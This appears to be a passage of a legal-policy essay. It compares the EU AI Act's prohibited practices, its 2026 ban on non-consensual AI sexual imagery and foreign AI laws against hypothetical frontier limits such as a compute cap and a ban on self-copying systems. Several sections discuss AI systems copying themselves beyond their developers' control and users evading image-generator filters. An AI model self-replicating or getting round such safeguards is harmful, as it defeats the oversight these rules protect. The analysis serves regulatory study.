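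Corry did not write about the AI Act, and there is a good objection to applying his work this way. The amount of compute behind a model doesn't harm anybody directly but makes certain harms possible, so a compute cap would be both a ban and a measure against a risk in Corry's sense. The existing prohibitions don't look exceptional either. Parliament and the Council passed them in the ordinary way, they have no end date, and several mainly concern privacy at work or in public places. Proportionality, which was the White Paper's reason for a risk-based approach, explains the short list more simply. A ban burdens companies more than any other rule, so legislators want a stronger reason for it.

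The security half of the distinction also has problems. According to *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), apocalyptic images of climate change rarely led to exceptional measures and instead helped to advance risk management. If the same holds for AI, campaigners who describe frontier models as a threat to humanity could end up with more risk assessments and no bans.

Corry's distinction is still useful for describing two ways of arguing, but it doesn't show that a risk-based law can't include a limit on development.

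### Who can change the list

The Commission can change the Act's list of high-risk uses by itself, but not the list of banned practices in Article 5. The high-risk uses are in Annex III, under eight area headings such as employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Commission can add, change or remove uses by a delegated act, which is a legal measure that Parliament and the Council have authorised it to adopt within limits they set.

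According to the European Commission, a new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as that of uses already on the list. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider factors such as the system's purpose, how widely people are likely to use it, what data it processes, and how much harm it has done or could do. "Technological novelty or public concern" alone is not enough to add a use. To remove one, the Commission must show that the risk is no longer high and that removal would not reduce the overall level of protection.

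Only new legislation can change Article 5, and the Commission must propose it and Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. The Act lists criteria for high-risk uses but not for new bans, so the Commission says it had to infer its criteria from the reasoning behind the law.

The quicker procedure wouldn't help someone who wants to limit frontier development. Training a general-purpose model falls under none of the eight areas, and the Commission can't add a ninth by delegated act. Even if it could, training would only become a high-risk use, which is lawful for anyone who meets the requirements.

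The Act does require the Commission to assess once a year whether either list needs amending and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page. If necessary, the Commission must also propose amendments, taking into account developments in technology and the effects of AI on health and safety and on fundamental rights.

Two details in Article 112 support the scale reading. The Commission must consider health and safety as well as fundamental rights, and the AI Office must develop a method for evaluating "risk levels" to guide the reviews, including those of the banned practices. One could fairly argue from this that legislators expected new bans to come from an assessment of risk, in which a large enough danger to safety would count. The Commission could reasonably answer that the paragraph requiring the method ties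 it to "the criteria outlined in the relevant Articles", and that Recital 28 does not include safety among its reasons for the bans. I would not call the question closed, because no court has ruled on it.

### The first review

The Commission should have finished its first review in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported in March that the Commission had missed the deadline. It adopted the review on 20 May 2026 as COM(2026) 234.

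The European Commission set "at least two cumulative conditions" for considering a change to Article 5:

- Some new kind of AI practice damages EU values or Charter rights, and none of the current bans reaches it.
- Other EU legislation leaves a gap, so that the Act's bans need another look.

The two conditions are cumulative, so a practice has to meet both. The first turns the values reading into a test, and the Commission adds that the practice should be "especially harmful and abusive". Under the second, even an abusive practice stays off the list if other laws deal with it well enough. But the Commission concedes that other laws approach these problems from different angles, with different enforcement, and might not sufficiently address the overall risks of an unacceptable practice.

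It then looked for evidence in three places: the member states, a public consultation, and records of incidents.

At a meeting of the relevant group on 13 May 2025, most member states saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They had little experience to go on, since the bans had applied for only three months and the enforcement rules would not apply until August 2026. They generally thought a change would make more sense later, which does not mean they considered the list complete.

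One member state suggested a new ban on AI systems meant for writing or spreading malware that could damage critical infrastructure, break into databases or endanger fundamental rights. Of the suggestions in the review, this comes closest to the concerns about frontier models. The Commission replied that existing EU laws, such as the Cyber Solidarity Act and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risks sufficiently. It flagged the matter for further monitoring.

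The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 replies. Companies sent 150 of them and business or other associations 93, compared with 56 from civil society organisations, 11 from research institutes and 7 from universities. Another 138 came from individuals. Slightly more than 10% of the replies proposed additional bans.

That figure is a weak guide to public opinion on banning AI. The consultation mainly covered the rules for high-risk systems and added several questions about the two lists. The Commission also counted everyone who skipped the question about new bans as satisfied with the current list, so the results don't show how many of the remaining 90% had considered the question.

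The Commission found that the Act already covered many of the suggestions, through either an existing ban or the rules for high-risk and transparency-risk systems. Others didn't meet the threshold, including proposed bans on AI for managing migration, cloned voices in consumer products, and AI-generated personas in political messaging. The Commission marked a few repeated concerns for monitoring. Some respondents wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration, but the Commission saw no evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people there. Others raised addictive design, and the Commission pointed to the bans on manipulation and to consumer law.

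The review doesn't report any member state or respondent asking for a limit on frontier development, and it doesn't mention a compute cap, a ban on a capability such as self-copying, or a pause in training. But the Commission doesn't list the replies individually, so some of the roughly 55 respondents may have asked for such a limit. People who wanted one also had little reason to answer a consultation about software for employers and police forces.

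### Harms that have not happened yet

For incidents, the Commission relied mainly on a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor uses AI to collect reports of harm, largely from the media. It had 3,791 incidents for the period from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, and the European Commission sorted them into six groups:

- Almost half were outside the Act's scope or sufficiently covered by other EU law. Many of these were about data protection, copyright or military uses.
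- About 10% concerned AI in regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles.
- Some involved missing disclosure, such as deepfakes without a label.
- Some were "hypothetical", meaning that they presented a risk but had caused no harm when someone reported them.
- About 20% were relevant to the bans in Article 5, or similar enough to need a closer look.
- About 10% were relevant to the high-risk uses in Annex III.

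The last two groups together make up the "around 30%" that the Commission studied in detail. It gives only rough proportions because many summaries in the database were too short to classify properly.

The Commission's treatment of hypothetical incidents matters most for frontier development. It excluded them from its detailed analysis, which covered only damage that had occurred or was reasonably likely to occur because of the incident. This is a sensible way to get evidence for most uses of AI. If a hiring tool discriminates, rejected applicants will turn up sooner or later, and legislators can act on what happened to them. But the argument for a frontier limit is that some harms would be too large to wait for. A near miss in a laboratory, or a test in which a model does something alarming and no one gets hurt, could easily be classed as hypothetical and excluded.

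The Commission's method therefore takes severity into account only after something has gone wrong, or nearly has. This limit comes from how the Commission gathered its evidence, not from the values reading, on which a practice can be wrong before anyone is hurt. The Commission could gather evidence differently next time, and it has said that its future monitoring will also cover technological developments and emerging risks.

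The analysis identified two areas. The first, AI systems that facilitate scams and financial fraud, may already fall under the bans on manipulation and exploitation if the financial harm is significant. The second was AI-generated sexual images of real people and child sexual abuse material. The Commission concluded that the existing bans did not cover the systems that generate this material, because they don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. This was the only potential gap in Article 5 that the review identified, and legislators were already closing it.

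The Commission said it was too early to judge the rest, and that a more substantive evaluation would be possible only after the bans had applied for at least a year. When it said this, the bans had already applied for more than fifteen months, but the evidence dated from the spring and summer of 2025. The next review is due in 2026.

### The three drafts against the two conditions

The Commission has not assessed a rule like drafts A, B or C, so anyone predicting its answer has to infer it from how it handled other proposals.

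Draft A, the compute cap, would probably fail the first condition. A training run above 10^27 FLOP might produce a model that helps chemists, poisoners, or both, and the amount of compute does not itself undermine anyone's rights. Supporters would have to argue that compute is a proxy for a severe risk to life, but the Commission has so far asked for abusive practices, not indicators that one may follow. The draft would also have trouble meeting the second condition, because the Commission could point to the duties the Act already places on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

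Draft B, the ban on self-copying systems, has a better chance on the values criterion. A program that spreads to other people's computers and keeps running interferes with their property and probably with their data. But malware does the same, and the Commission has already said that existing law seems to cover malware sufficiently. Supporters could object that laws against attacks are written for human attackers, and that when a system copies itself without instructions, nobody may have the necessary intent. This gap seems to me at least plausible. The word "able" is a bigger obstacle, because a system that could copy itself but never has would be a hypothetical risk under the review's method.

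Draft C, the conditional pause, is the hardest to fit into the first condition because it forbids training that nobody has yet found safe, rather than a practice that violates EU values. That training may well be found safe later. Draft C does better than the compute cap on the second condition, because supporters can say that a duty to assess and reduce risks leaves a gap by not requiring developers to wait for permission.

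The Commission would be unlikely to recommend any of the three under its present method, though draft B would come closest. That method binds only the Commission, and only loosely. Parliament and the Council can adopt the scale reading if they prefer it, and they can act without waiting for a review. Bertuzzi reported in March 2026, two months before the Commission published its findings, that lawmakers and governments were already pushing for a ban on sexual deepfakes in talks on another set of amendments. A frontier limit could take the same route if a suitable bill were open and majorities in both institutions wanted it.

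## The 2026 ban on AI-made sexual imagery: the first addition to the list

The ban on AI-made sexual imagery is the only addition to Article 5 so far. It does not concern the training of frontier models, but it comes closer to banning a capability than the original eight items do, because a company can break it by releasing a system it never meant for such images.

### How the ban became law

Fake pornography of real people has been spreading since about 2017, and users have downloaded the apps behind it hundreds of millions of times, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In the best-known case, around New Year 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company runs there, make sexualised pictures of real people, including minors. Entrevue links Grok to millions of explicit images. After the backlash, X announced limits on the image tool and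 several countries restricted access to the network, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). Grok is a general chatbot, so a ban on purpose-built "nudification" apps alone would not have covered it.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and postpone its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal contained no new prohibition, and Parliament and the Council added the ban in March 2026. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament and one of the ban's architects, thought the Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with sexual deepfakes. FoxxeLabs' *EU Strikes Deal on AI Act Amendments, Bans Non-Consensual Intimate AI Images* (2026) calls the ban the most consequential change in the Council's position.

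| Date | Step | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the omnibus, without the ban | – |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its amendments | 127 |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a deal | 42 |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the deal | 40 |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it | 13 |
| 8 July 2026 | Date of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | 9 |
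| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes the regulation | 16 |
| 27 July 2026 | The regulation enters into force | 3 |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply | 128 |

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the two dates for Parliament. A Portuguese government notice, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, gives the date of the deal, and the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) gives the date of the Council's approval. The Commission published its review thirteen days after the deal and found that the existing bans did not cover these systems.

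The process took 378 days. Just over two thirds of that time was the four months before Parliament settled its amendments and the four months that companies had to bring their systems into line. The negotiation between the two institutions took six weeks. The original Act took about three years from the 2021 proposal to its adoption in June 2024.

The bill itself is part of the explanation. Without the omnibus, the rules for many high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, so Parliament and the Council had to finish before then. The regulation entered into force six days before that date. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, but members were voting on the whole package, so the result doesn't show how many of them cared about the ban.

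Supporters of a frontier limit could wait for a similar bill, but they would find it harder to match this ban's other advantage, that huge numbers of the images already existed. Legislators justify the change in Recital 10 of the new regulation by citing the "deployment and widespread use" of the systems.

### What the two new points cover

The final text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, splits the ban into two points:

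- Point (ba) is about adults as well as children. It bans placing on the market, putting into service or using a system that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing the intimate parts of an identifiable person, or showing such a person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban falls away if the person has consented to that particular generation or manipulation, and the consent has to be explicit, informed and freely given.
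- Point (bb) bans the same three acts for an AI system that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material, as a 2011 EU directive defines it. The exception is for cases where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers, for example, police officers who handle such material to investigate a crime.

Like the bans on face scraping and emotion recognition, these two points require no proof of harm. Much still falls outside them, and legislators explain the limits in Recital 12, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles.

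"Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body. A believable nude of a politician riding a dragon is still realistic, because only the setting is absurd. A cartoon or a physically impossible body is not. The ban covers only pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so clothing try-on apps are lawful as long as they don't expose intimate parts. Medical simulations are also lawful if the patient consents. Under a new paragraph 1b, brightening an existing nude photo or adding a caption doesn't count as "manipulating" it, because the edit exposes nothing more.

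These limits can leave out well-known cases. Attack of the Fanboy mentions viral fake pictures of the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie. If such a picture shows no intimate parts, a system that makes nothing worse does not fall under point (ba), however humiliating the picture is.

Some people who work on digital rights think the ban is too narrow. Belén Luna Sanz objects to the requirement that the victim be identifiable, which she thinks makes protection harder to get. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher, says the person who makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, rather than the victim having to prove its absence. Recital 12 partly meets her objection for purpose-built apps, since their providers are supposed to include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. It does less for victims of a general-purpose system, whose provider has no reason to ask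 anyone for consent.

The legislators' reasons also bear on the dispute over what "unacceptable risk" means. Recital 11 first appeals to values and rights, calling the imagery sexual violence and abuse. It then describes a "severe risk" to health, safety and fundamental rights, and says the systems "enable abuse at scale". Recital 28 of the original Act did not list safety among its reasons for the bans. Anyone who wants to ban another practice because it is dangerous can now cite a recent example in which legislators at least mentioned danger, although they did so alongside an obvious violation of somebody's rights.

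### When a provider breaks the ban

Read on their own, points (ba) and (bb) could cover almost any image generator, since most of them can produce a nude in some circumstances. Legislators narrowed them in a new paragraph 1a. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system in either of these situations:

- Intended purpose: the provider means the system to generate or manipulate such material.
- Foreseeable output without safeguards: the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A user can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

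Each condition in the foreseeable-output rule narrows it. "Foreseeable" protects a company that had no reason to expect the result. "Reproducible" seems to exclude an output that nobody can get again, although the regulation sets no success rate above which an output counts as reproducible. "Significant technical modification" protects a provider whose system makes these images only after someone has substantially rebuilt it.

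That leaves the safeguards, which must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account. They must also allow the provider to correct misuse that it observes or that people report. The examples in Recital 12 range from the start of development to the day-to-day running of a service:

- cleaning the training data, for instance by removing nude pictures
- refusal training, in which developers train a model to turn down certain requests
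- filters on users' requests and on the finished images
- restrictions on use, systems that detect abuse, and channels for reporting it

Under Recital 12, a safeguard is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the material or "sufficiently" reduces its likelihood. "Sufficiently reduce" is weaker than "reliably prevent", the phrase in the binding text, and lawyers will probably argue about the difference. The standard will also rise as the state of the art improves, so a filter that met it in 2026 may not be good enough in 2028.

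The Commission's non-binding guidelines had already asked providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against misuse that would break the older bans. For sexual imagery, the same idea is now in the Act itself. This changes what a ban means on this list, because an image generator that could produce illegal nudes becomes lawful once its safeguards are good enough, whereas no filter can make social scoring lawful. The treatment of image generators is closer to how the Act treats high-risk systems. The main difference is that the provider of a high-risk system has to meet a long set of requirements, while the provider of an image generator has to meet only this one to stay outside Article 5.

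### When a user breaks it

The ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only if they use the system *for the purpose of* making such material. Recital 12 covers deployers who trick a well-protected system into making it and those who take advantage of a badly protected one, but not those who make it by accident. An advertising agency that asks for a beach scene and gets a nude of a recognisable actress has not broken the ban. The agency may also keep using a generator with poor safeguards for lawful work, even though the provider should not have released it in that state.

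Elsewhere in Article 5 the deployer's position can be worse, since the ban on harmful manipulation doesn't require any bad intention.

It is less clear whether the ban covers private users. Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Nacktbilder sind seit 2. Dezember EU-weit verboten* (2026) notes that the Commission describes the ban as applying to everyone who uses the apps for this purpose, while Article 2 of the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal reasons from the duties of deployers. Private use that falls under this exemption is left to criminal law, which varies from country to country. In Germany, private individuals who make a deepfake do not automatically commit a crime, according to Deutschlandfunk's *EU verbietet "Nudifier-Apps"* (2026), and the government plans a new offence for sexual deepfakes. The Commission's earlier guidelines do not treat criminal activity as purely personal,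 so the same private act might count as banned "use" in a country where it is a crime but not in a neighbouring one.

### Three systems

The two provider rules are easiest to tell apart by applying them to invented products.

The first product is an app advertised as able to undress anyone in a photo. Such images are its intended purpose, so the provider breaks the ban by offering it in the EU. Filters wouldn't help, because they would block the app's only function. The app would be lawful only if it were limited to people who had agreed to appear in the pictures and had a reliable way of checking their consent.

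A cautious provider might rename the app "Outfit Studio" and advertise it for trying on clothes, which would make the intended purpose harder to prove because advertising counts as evidence of it. The foreseeable-output rule closes most of this loophole, since the name doesn't matter if the app removes clothes on request and nothing stops it. The penalty may be modest for a small company, though. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the maximum for most companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but that small companies face whichever is lower. For an app maker with a turnover of €2 million, the maximum is €140,000.

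The next product is a general image generator that a company runs on its own website, with filters on requests and results. The company doesn't intend it for nudes, so only the foreseeable-output rule matters. The model may well be able to draw a naked body, since it has learned what bodies look like, but that is lawful if the filters are adequate. Suppose users then discover that asking for "a Renaissance painting of" a named colleague gets a nude past the filters every time. The output is now reproducible and foreseeable, so the company has to fix the problem. It can do so for all users at once because it controls the website. If it ignores reports of the problem, it loses its protection.

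Philipp Hacker, a German professor of digital law, expects the ban to make large companies think harder about such measures. This seems right. X limited Grok's image tool under public pressure, but a provider in the same position today would have a legal duty to act.

The third product is an open-weight image model. Its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer includes a filter with the model, and a user removes the filter.

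Whether the developer has broken the ban depends largely on how hard it was for the user to remove the safeguards. If the user can switch off a separate filter program by changing one setting, it is difficult to call that a "significant technical modification", and the developer should have expected it. If the model was trained without nude images and the user has to retrain it on thousands of them, the developer has probably not broken the ban. Most cases will fall between these two, and neither the regulation nor its recitals set a threshold.

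The developer also can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Recital 12 makes some allowance for this by requiring only corrections that are reasonable for the specific system, considering how it was released, including as open source. The duty before release therefore matters more for an open-weight developer than for a company that offers its system through a website, because complying with it may be the developer's only real chance to prevent misuse.

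The developer might also escape the ban because Article 5 covers AI systems, and published weights without an interface are arguably only a model. The provider would then be whoever packages the weights into a usable program. But Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, which suggests that legislators expected the ban to cover at least some of them.

If the user who removed the filter offers the altered version to others as a nudification service, they become a provider themselves, with the banned purpose. If they use it at work to make such pictures, they are a deployer with the banned purpose. If they use it at home, they may fall outside the Act. Berliner Zeitung points out that it is still unclear how authorities will deal with locally installed models.

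### Does this ban a capability?

Descriptions of the ban differ on whether it targets the technology itself. Lagodinsky said his idea was to "tackle the technology behind it and ban it". Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, says the rules concern the systems' intended purpose and how people use them, and do not prohibit the technology.

The enacted text gives Lagodinsky some support. Under the foreseeable-output rule, a violation requires neither intent nor an actual image. An authority could find one on the day of release by testing how the system responds to requests. The text also includes "capabilities" and "training" among the things that can make a system illegal. Each of the original eight items depends on what a system does or what someone wants it for, while the new rule depends on what people can make a system do.

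Berdaï's argument is the stronger one on the whole. The ban covers the usual acts of supplying and using a system, so a company does not break it by building an image model with no safeguards and keeping it in the laboratory. Even after release, the capability is lawful as long as the system has adequate safeguards. According to Recital 12, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" that let a system make or alter images, video or audio.

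That sentence could be read narrowly, as protecting the ability to make images in general but not the specific ability to undress people. Legislators would then have been reassuring only the makers of ordinary image tools. On a wider reading, they never meant to target development, whatever the model learns. The two readings lead to much the same result in practice, because the Act's exemption for research and development before release protects the company anyway.

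Still, the ban influences how companies train models. The listed safeguards include data cleaning and refusal training, which are hard to add just before a launch. Removing nude pictures from the training data, for example, makes a model less able to generate sexual imagery. But a company may also comply by building the full capability and controlling access to it. In effect, the law bans releasing the capability without adequate protection.

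The Commission published draft guidelines on the new points on 2 December, the day the ban began to apply, and is collecting comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). They supplement the 2025 guidelines on the older bans, as the Romanian news article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* reports. Berliner Zeitung expects them to clarify which safeguards count as adequate, which could be their most important effect on the capability question. If the Commission accepts good filters as enough, developers can keep training models as they like, but if it also expects them to clean their training data, the ban will come closer to a rule about what a model may learn.

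By the time the comment period on the guidelines closes, the ban will have applied for 37 days, and companies had to prepare for it without knowing what the Commission considers "adequate". The guidelines for the original list were also late, appearing two days after those bans took effect.

### What draft B could borrow

The weakest word in draft B, the ban on developing systems able to copy themselves, is "able", and the new item has much better wording. Legislators could ban a system if self-copying is its intended purpose or a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that adequate safeguards don't prevent. Developers could test for that before release. The condition about significant technical modification would also mean they aren't responsible for what a determined expert might eventually build from their model.

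Under point (ba), whether a picture is lawful depends partly on whether the person in it agreed. A version of draft B could also include a consent test, based on whether the owners of the computers agreed to the copying. The present wording might cover AI systems that copy themselves onto more of a company's own machines when demand rises, as cloud software routinely does.

Other parts of the new item fit badly, because the harms differ:

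- *Reproducible* suits image generators, where a single freak output is one picture. A model that copies itself in one run out of ten thousand might not count as doing so reproducibly, but one successful escape is exactly what draft B is supposed to prevent.
- The duty to correct misuse assumes that the provider still controls the system. It makes sense for a website. After a system has copied itself to strangers' computers, the provider may have nothing left to correct.
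- The narrow rule for deployers excludes accidents. With sexual imagery that is reasonable, since most of the harm comes from people who want the pictures. With self-copying, the case that worries people most is the one in which no human wanted it to happen.

Drafters would have to change these parts, probably by requiring stronger safeguards before release and by dropping the purpose condition for deployers.

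Supporters of draft B could not borrow the verb "develop" from points (ba) and (bb), which do not restrict development. The sentence in Recital 12 protects development, though it concerns only "this prohibition" and wouldn't stop legislators from writing a different one. But legislators chose to protect development even in a ban on some of the industry's least defensible products, so supporters of draft B would have to explain why self-copying deserves harsher treatment.

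The new item is of little use for the other two drafts. Draft A, the compute cap, depends on the size of a training run, but points (ba) and (bb) do not. Draft C, the conditional pause, requires an authority's approval before training continues, whereas under the new item the provider judges its own safeguards, releases the system, and is accountable for them afterwards.

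## What AI laws outside the EU prohibit

Even the EU's newest ban does not cover AI development, but some laws elsewhere do. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a person may not "develop or deploy" certain AI systems. Vietnam bans developing AI for certain purposes, and Kazakhstan bans the "creation" of systems with certain capabilities. Supporters of draft B, the ban on developing self-copying systems, might want the EU to imitate these laws. However, none of them limits how capable a model can be, for reasons that differ from law to law.

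| | Brazil | Kazakhstan | Vietnam | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | Bill; the Senate has passed it, the Chamber of Deputies has not | Law in force since 18 January 2026 | Law in force since 1 March 2026 | Law in force since 1 January 2026 |
| What it bans | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerability; social scoring by government; predicting crime; child sexual abuse material; autonomous weapons | Manipulation; exploiting vulnerability; social scoring; unlawful use of personal data; discriminatory biometric sorting; emotion recognition without consent; output that other laws ban | Illegal acts; harmful deception; exploiting vulnerable groups; dangerous fake content; unlawful use of data; disabling human oversight; hiding required information | Inciting self-harm, violence or crime; violating constitutional rights; unlawful discrimination; child sexual material and illegal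 deepfakes; for government bodies, social scoring and some biometric identification |
| Forbidden act | Developing, implementing, using | Creating and operating | Mainly developing, providing, deploying, using | Mainly developing and deploying |
| Is intent required? | Most items need a purpose | Generally no | The main items need a purpose | Yes, for the bans on private companies |
| Who can add items | Open to additions, on campaigners' reading | Parliament | The National Assembly | The state legislature |
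| General-purpose models | Separate duties, no ban | Absent from the bans | The state promotes them | Absent from the bans |

### Brazil's bill

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is the closest of the four to the EU AI Act in structure. Vilela, in the newspaper BSB Capital, lists its risk levels as excessive, high, medium and low. The bill would ban all systems in the excessive category. Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of Brazilian digital-rights groups, describes these as systems so harmful to fundamental rights that their potential benefits cannot outweigh the damage. Gasiola and colleagues found a similar balancing test behind the EU's list.

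The coalition also reads Brazil's list as allowing additions but not removals. If that is right, the list would be easier to extend than Article 5, which only a new EU law can change. But any added practice would still have to harm fundamental rights in the way the listed ones do, and this reading comes from campaigners who want a longer list.

A preliminary version of Brazil's AI bill, reproduced in Direitos na Rede (2024), banned only the "implementation and use" of the listed systems. The version the Senate passed later that year also bans developing them, but most of its bans apply only to systems with a particular purpose, such as inducing people to behave in ways that harm them. A company that trains a very large model to sell as an office assistant has no such purpose, so the ban on development would not affect it.

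Brazil's AI bill may never become law in this form. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's official record. It was still in committee on 5 November 2026, awaiting the rapporteur's opinion and with no date for a vote, according to *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom that cites the Chamber's record. If the deputies change anything, the bill goes back to the Senate. The Chamber has attached about 40 related bills that the deputies could draw on. In *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro*, Diniz and Redondo (2026) describe one of them, Bill 762/2026, as a competing design that concentrates on sectors where an error can mean the loss of lives, rights or essential services.

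### Texas: developing with intent

The first version of the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (Capriglione, 2025) was closer to EU law. It used the category of "high-risk" systems and was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The version the legislature passed has a list of prohibited practices but no risk levels.

Several of the bans apply to any person, including a private company:

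- developing or deploying a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to get someone to harm themselves, harm another person or commit a crime
- developing or deploying a system with the "sole intent" of violating someone's rights under the US Constitution
- developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, where a worse outcome for the group is not enough to prove the intent
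- developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual material or illegal deepfakes
- intentionally developing or distributing a system that holds sexual conversations by text while posing as a child

The Texas act's bans that most resemble Article 5, on social scoring and biometric identification, apply only to government bodies. The law firm Jackson Walker, in *Texas 89th Legislature*, calls the act friendly to innovation and notes that its most restrictive provisions apply to government agencies.

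These bans differ from a limit on capability because they depend on the developer's intent. Suppose two companies in Austin train identical models, one to build a chatbot that persuades lonely people to hurt themselves and the other to sell a study assistant. The first company breaks the law while it is still developing its chatbot, but the second does not, even though its model could produce the same messages. Testing the models would not show which company broke the law. A limit on capability would treat the two models alike.

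The phrase "sole intent" narrows the bans further, because a company that also has a legitimate aim falls outside them. A general image generator that produces a thousand illegal deepfakes among millions of lawful pictures would probably escape the Texas ban. The same product could be illegal under the EU's new rule on foreseeable output if its safeguards were poor.

The Texas item on sexual conversations requires the developer to build the system intentionally, but not to have any further bad aim. A company could therefore break it by deliberately building a product that behaves this way, whatever its reason. This is the closest Texas comes to banning what a system does, though it excludes a company whose chatbot picked up the behaviour by accident.

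An intent requirement would defeat most of Draft B's purpose. "No one may develop an AI system with the intent that it copy itself to other computers" would cover a criminal who builds a self-spreading program, but not a laboratory that trains a general agent and discovers during testing that it can copy itself.

Under the Texas law, a defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This protection makes sense because companies that risked a penalty for every bad test result would run fewer tests. But the law encourages companies to find dangerous behaviour without forbidding the systems that have it.

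Only the state's attorney general can sue, after giving the company notice and 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation. The attorney general may not seek penalties for a system that hasn't been deployed. This exception covers only penalties, so a court might still be able to order a company to stop development, but the company could argue that the legislature meant to exempt undeployed systems.

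### Vietnam: a ban that mentions training

Vietnam's law, like Texas's, bans developing AI only for certain purposes. In the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 7 bans developing, providing, deploying or using AI to commit illegal acts, to deceive people in ways that cause serious harm, to exploit vulnerable groups, or to spread fake content that could seriously damage national security or public order.

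Another part of Article 7 of Vietnam's law applies regardless of purpose. It forbids collecting, processing or using data to "develop, train, test, or operate" AI systems in violation of the laws on data, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity. A company can break this rule during a training run, before it has a product or a customer. The law also explicitly covers research and development, which the EU AI Act exempts until release.

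Vietnam's risk-based AI law already mentions training in its list of prohibited practices, which weakens the objection that draft A, the compute cap, could not go on such a list because it concerns training. However, the Vietnamese rule depends on whether the data are lawful. A company could use ten times the compute that draft A allows and still comply, provided it had the right to use every document in its training data.

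Vietnam's legislators show no wish to slow the development of large models. The law makes general-purpose models a priority for public research funding and includes them in the national AI infrastructure that the state will pay for. It sets three risk levels (high, medium and low), with no "unacceptable" level above them, and lists its bans in a separate article. The Prime Minister decides which systems count as high-risk, but Article 7 gives neither him nor the government the power to add bans. The ban on using AI for anything illegal can still expand, because it automatically covers any new offence in another law.

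### Kazakhstan: a ban on capabilities, on paper

Kazakhstan's law is the closest to draft B in wording. Article 17 of *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prohibits creating and operating AI systems "possessing one of the following functional capabilities" and lists seven. The items generally don't require intent, although the one on sorting people by biometric data applies only if the purpose is discrimination. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026) describes it as the first specialised AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc led by Russia.

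Read literally, Kazakhstan's ban would make it illegal to create an advanced chatbot there. The forbidden capabilities include determining a person's emotions without their consent, and any good chatbot can guess from a message that the writer is angry. They also include using manipulative methods that distort someone's behaviour, which a persuasive language model can do if a user asks.

The rest of the law makes that reading hard to accept. Its first stated goal is to develop AI and encourage its use. Most of the seven items also describe things a system does, such as collecting personal data illegally, rather than things it could do. Under Article 18, an owner who identifies a risk of one of these practices must act immediately to prevent and minimise the damage, which may mean suspending or shutting down the system. If the ability alone made a system illegal, letting the owner choose a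 smaller remedy would make little sense. The English text is also an unofficial translation, and "functional capabilities" may just mean product features.

Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes the new administrative offence as having two main parts, failing to disclose AI-generated content and causing harm through the use of AI. Neither part covers a person who has only built a forbidden system.

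The law's general risk levels would not help with frontier models either, because Kazakhstan rates a system by what would happen if it broke down or stopped. A program that controls a power grid is high-risk because its failure could cause an emergency. A half-trained frontier model would be minimal-risk, since its developer could switch it off without affecting anyone. Because the scale measures dependence on AI, it misses the concern behind draft rules A, B and C, which is that a system could work too well.

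### Weapons, oversight and self-copying

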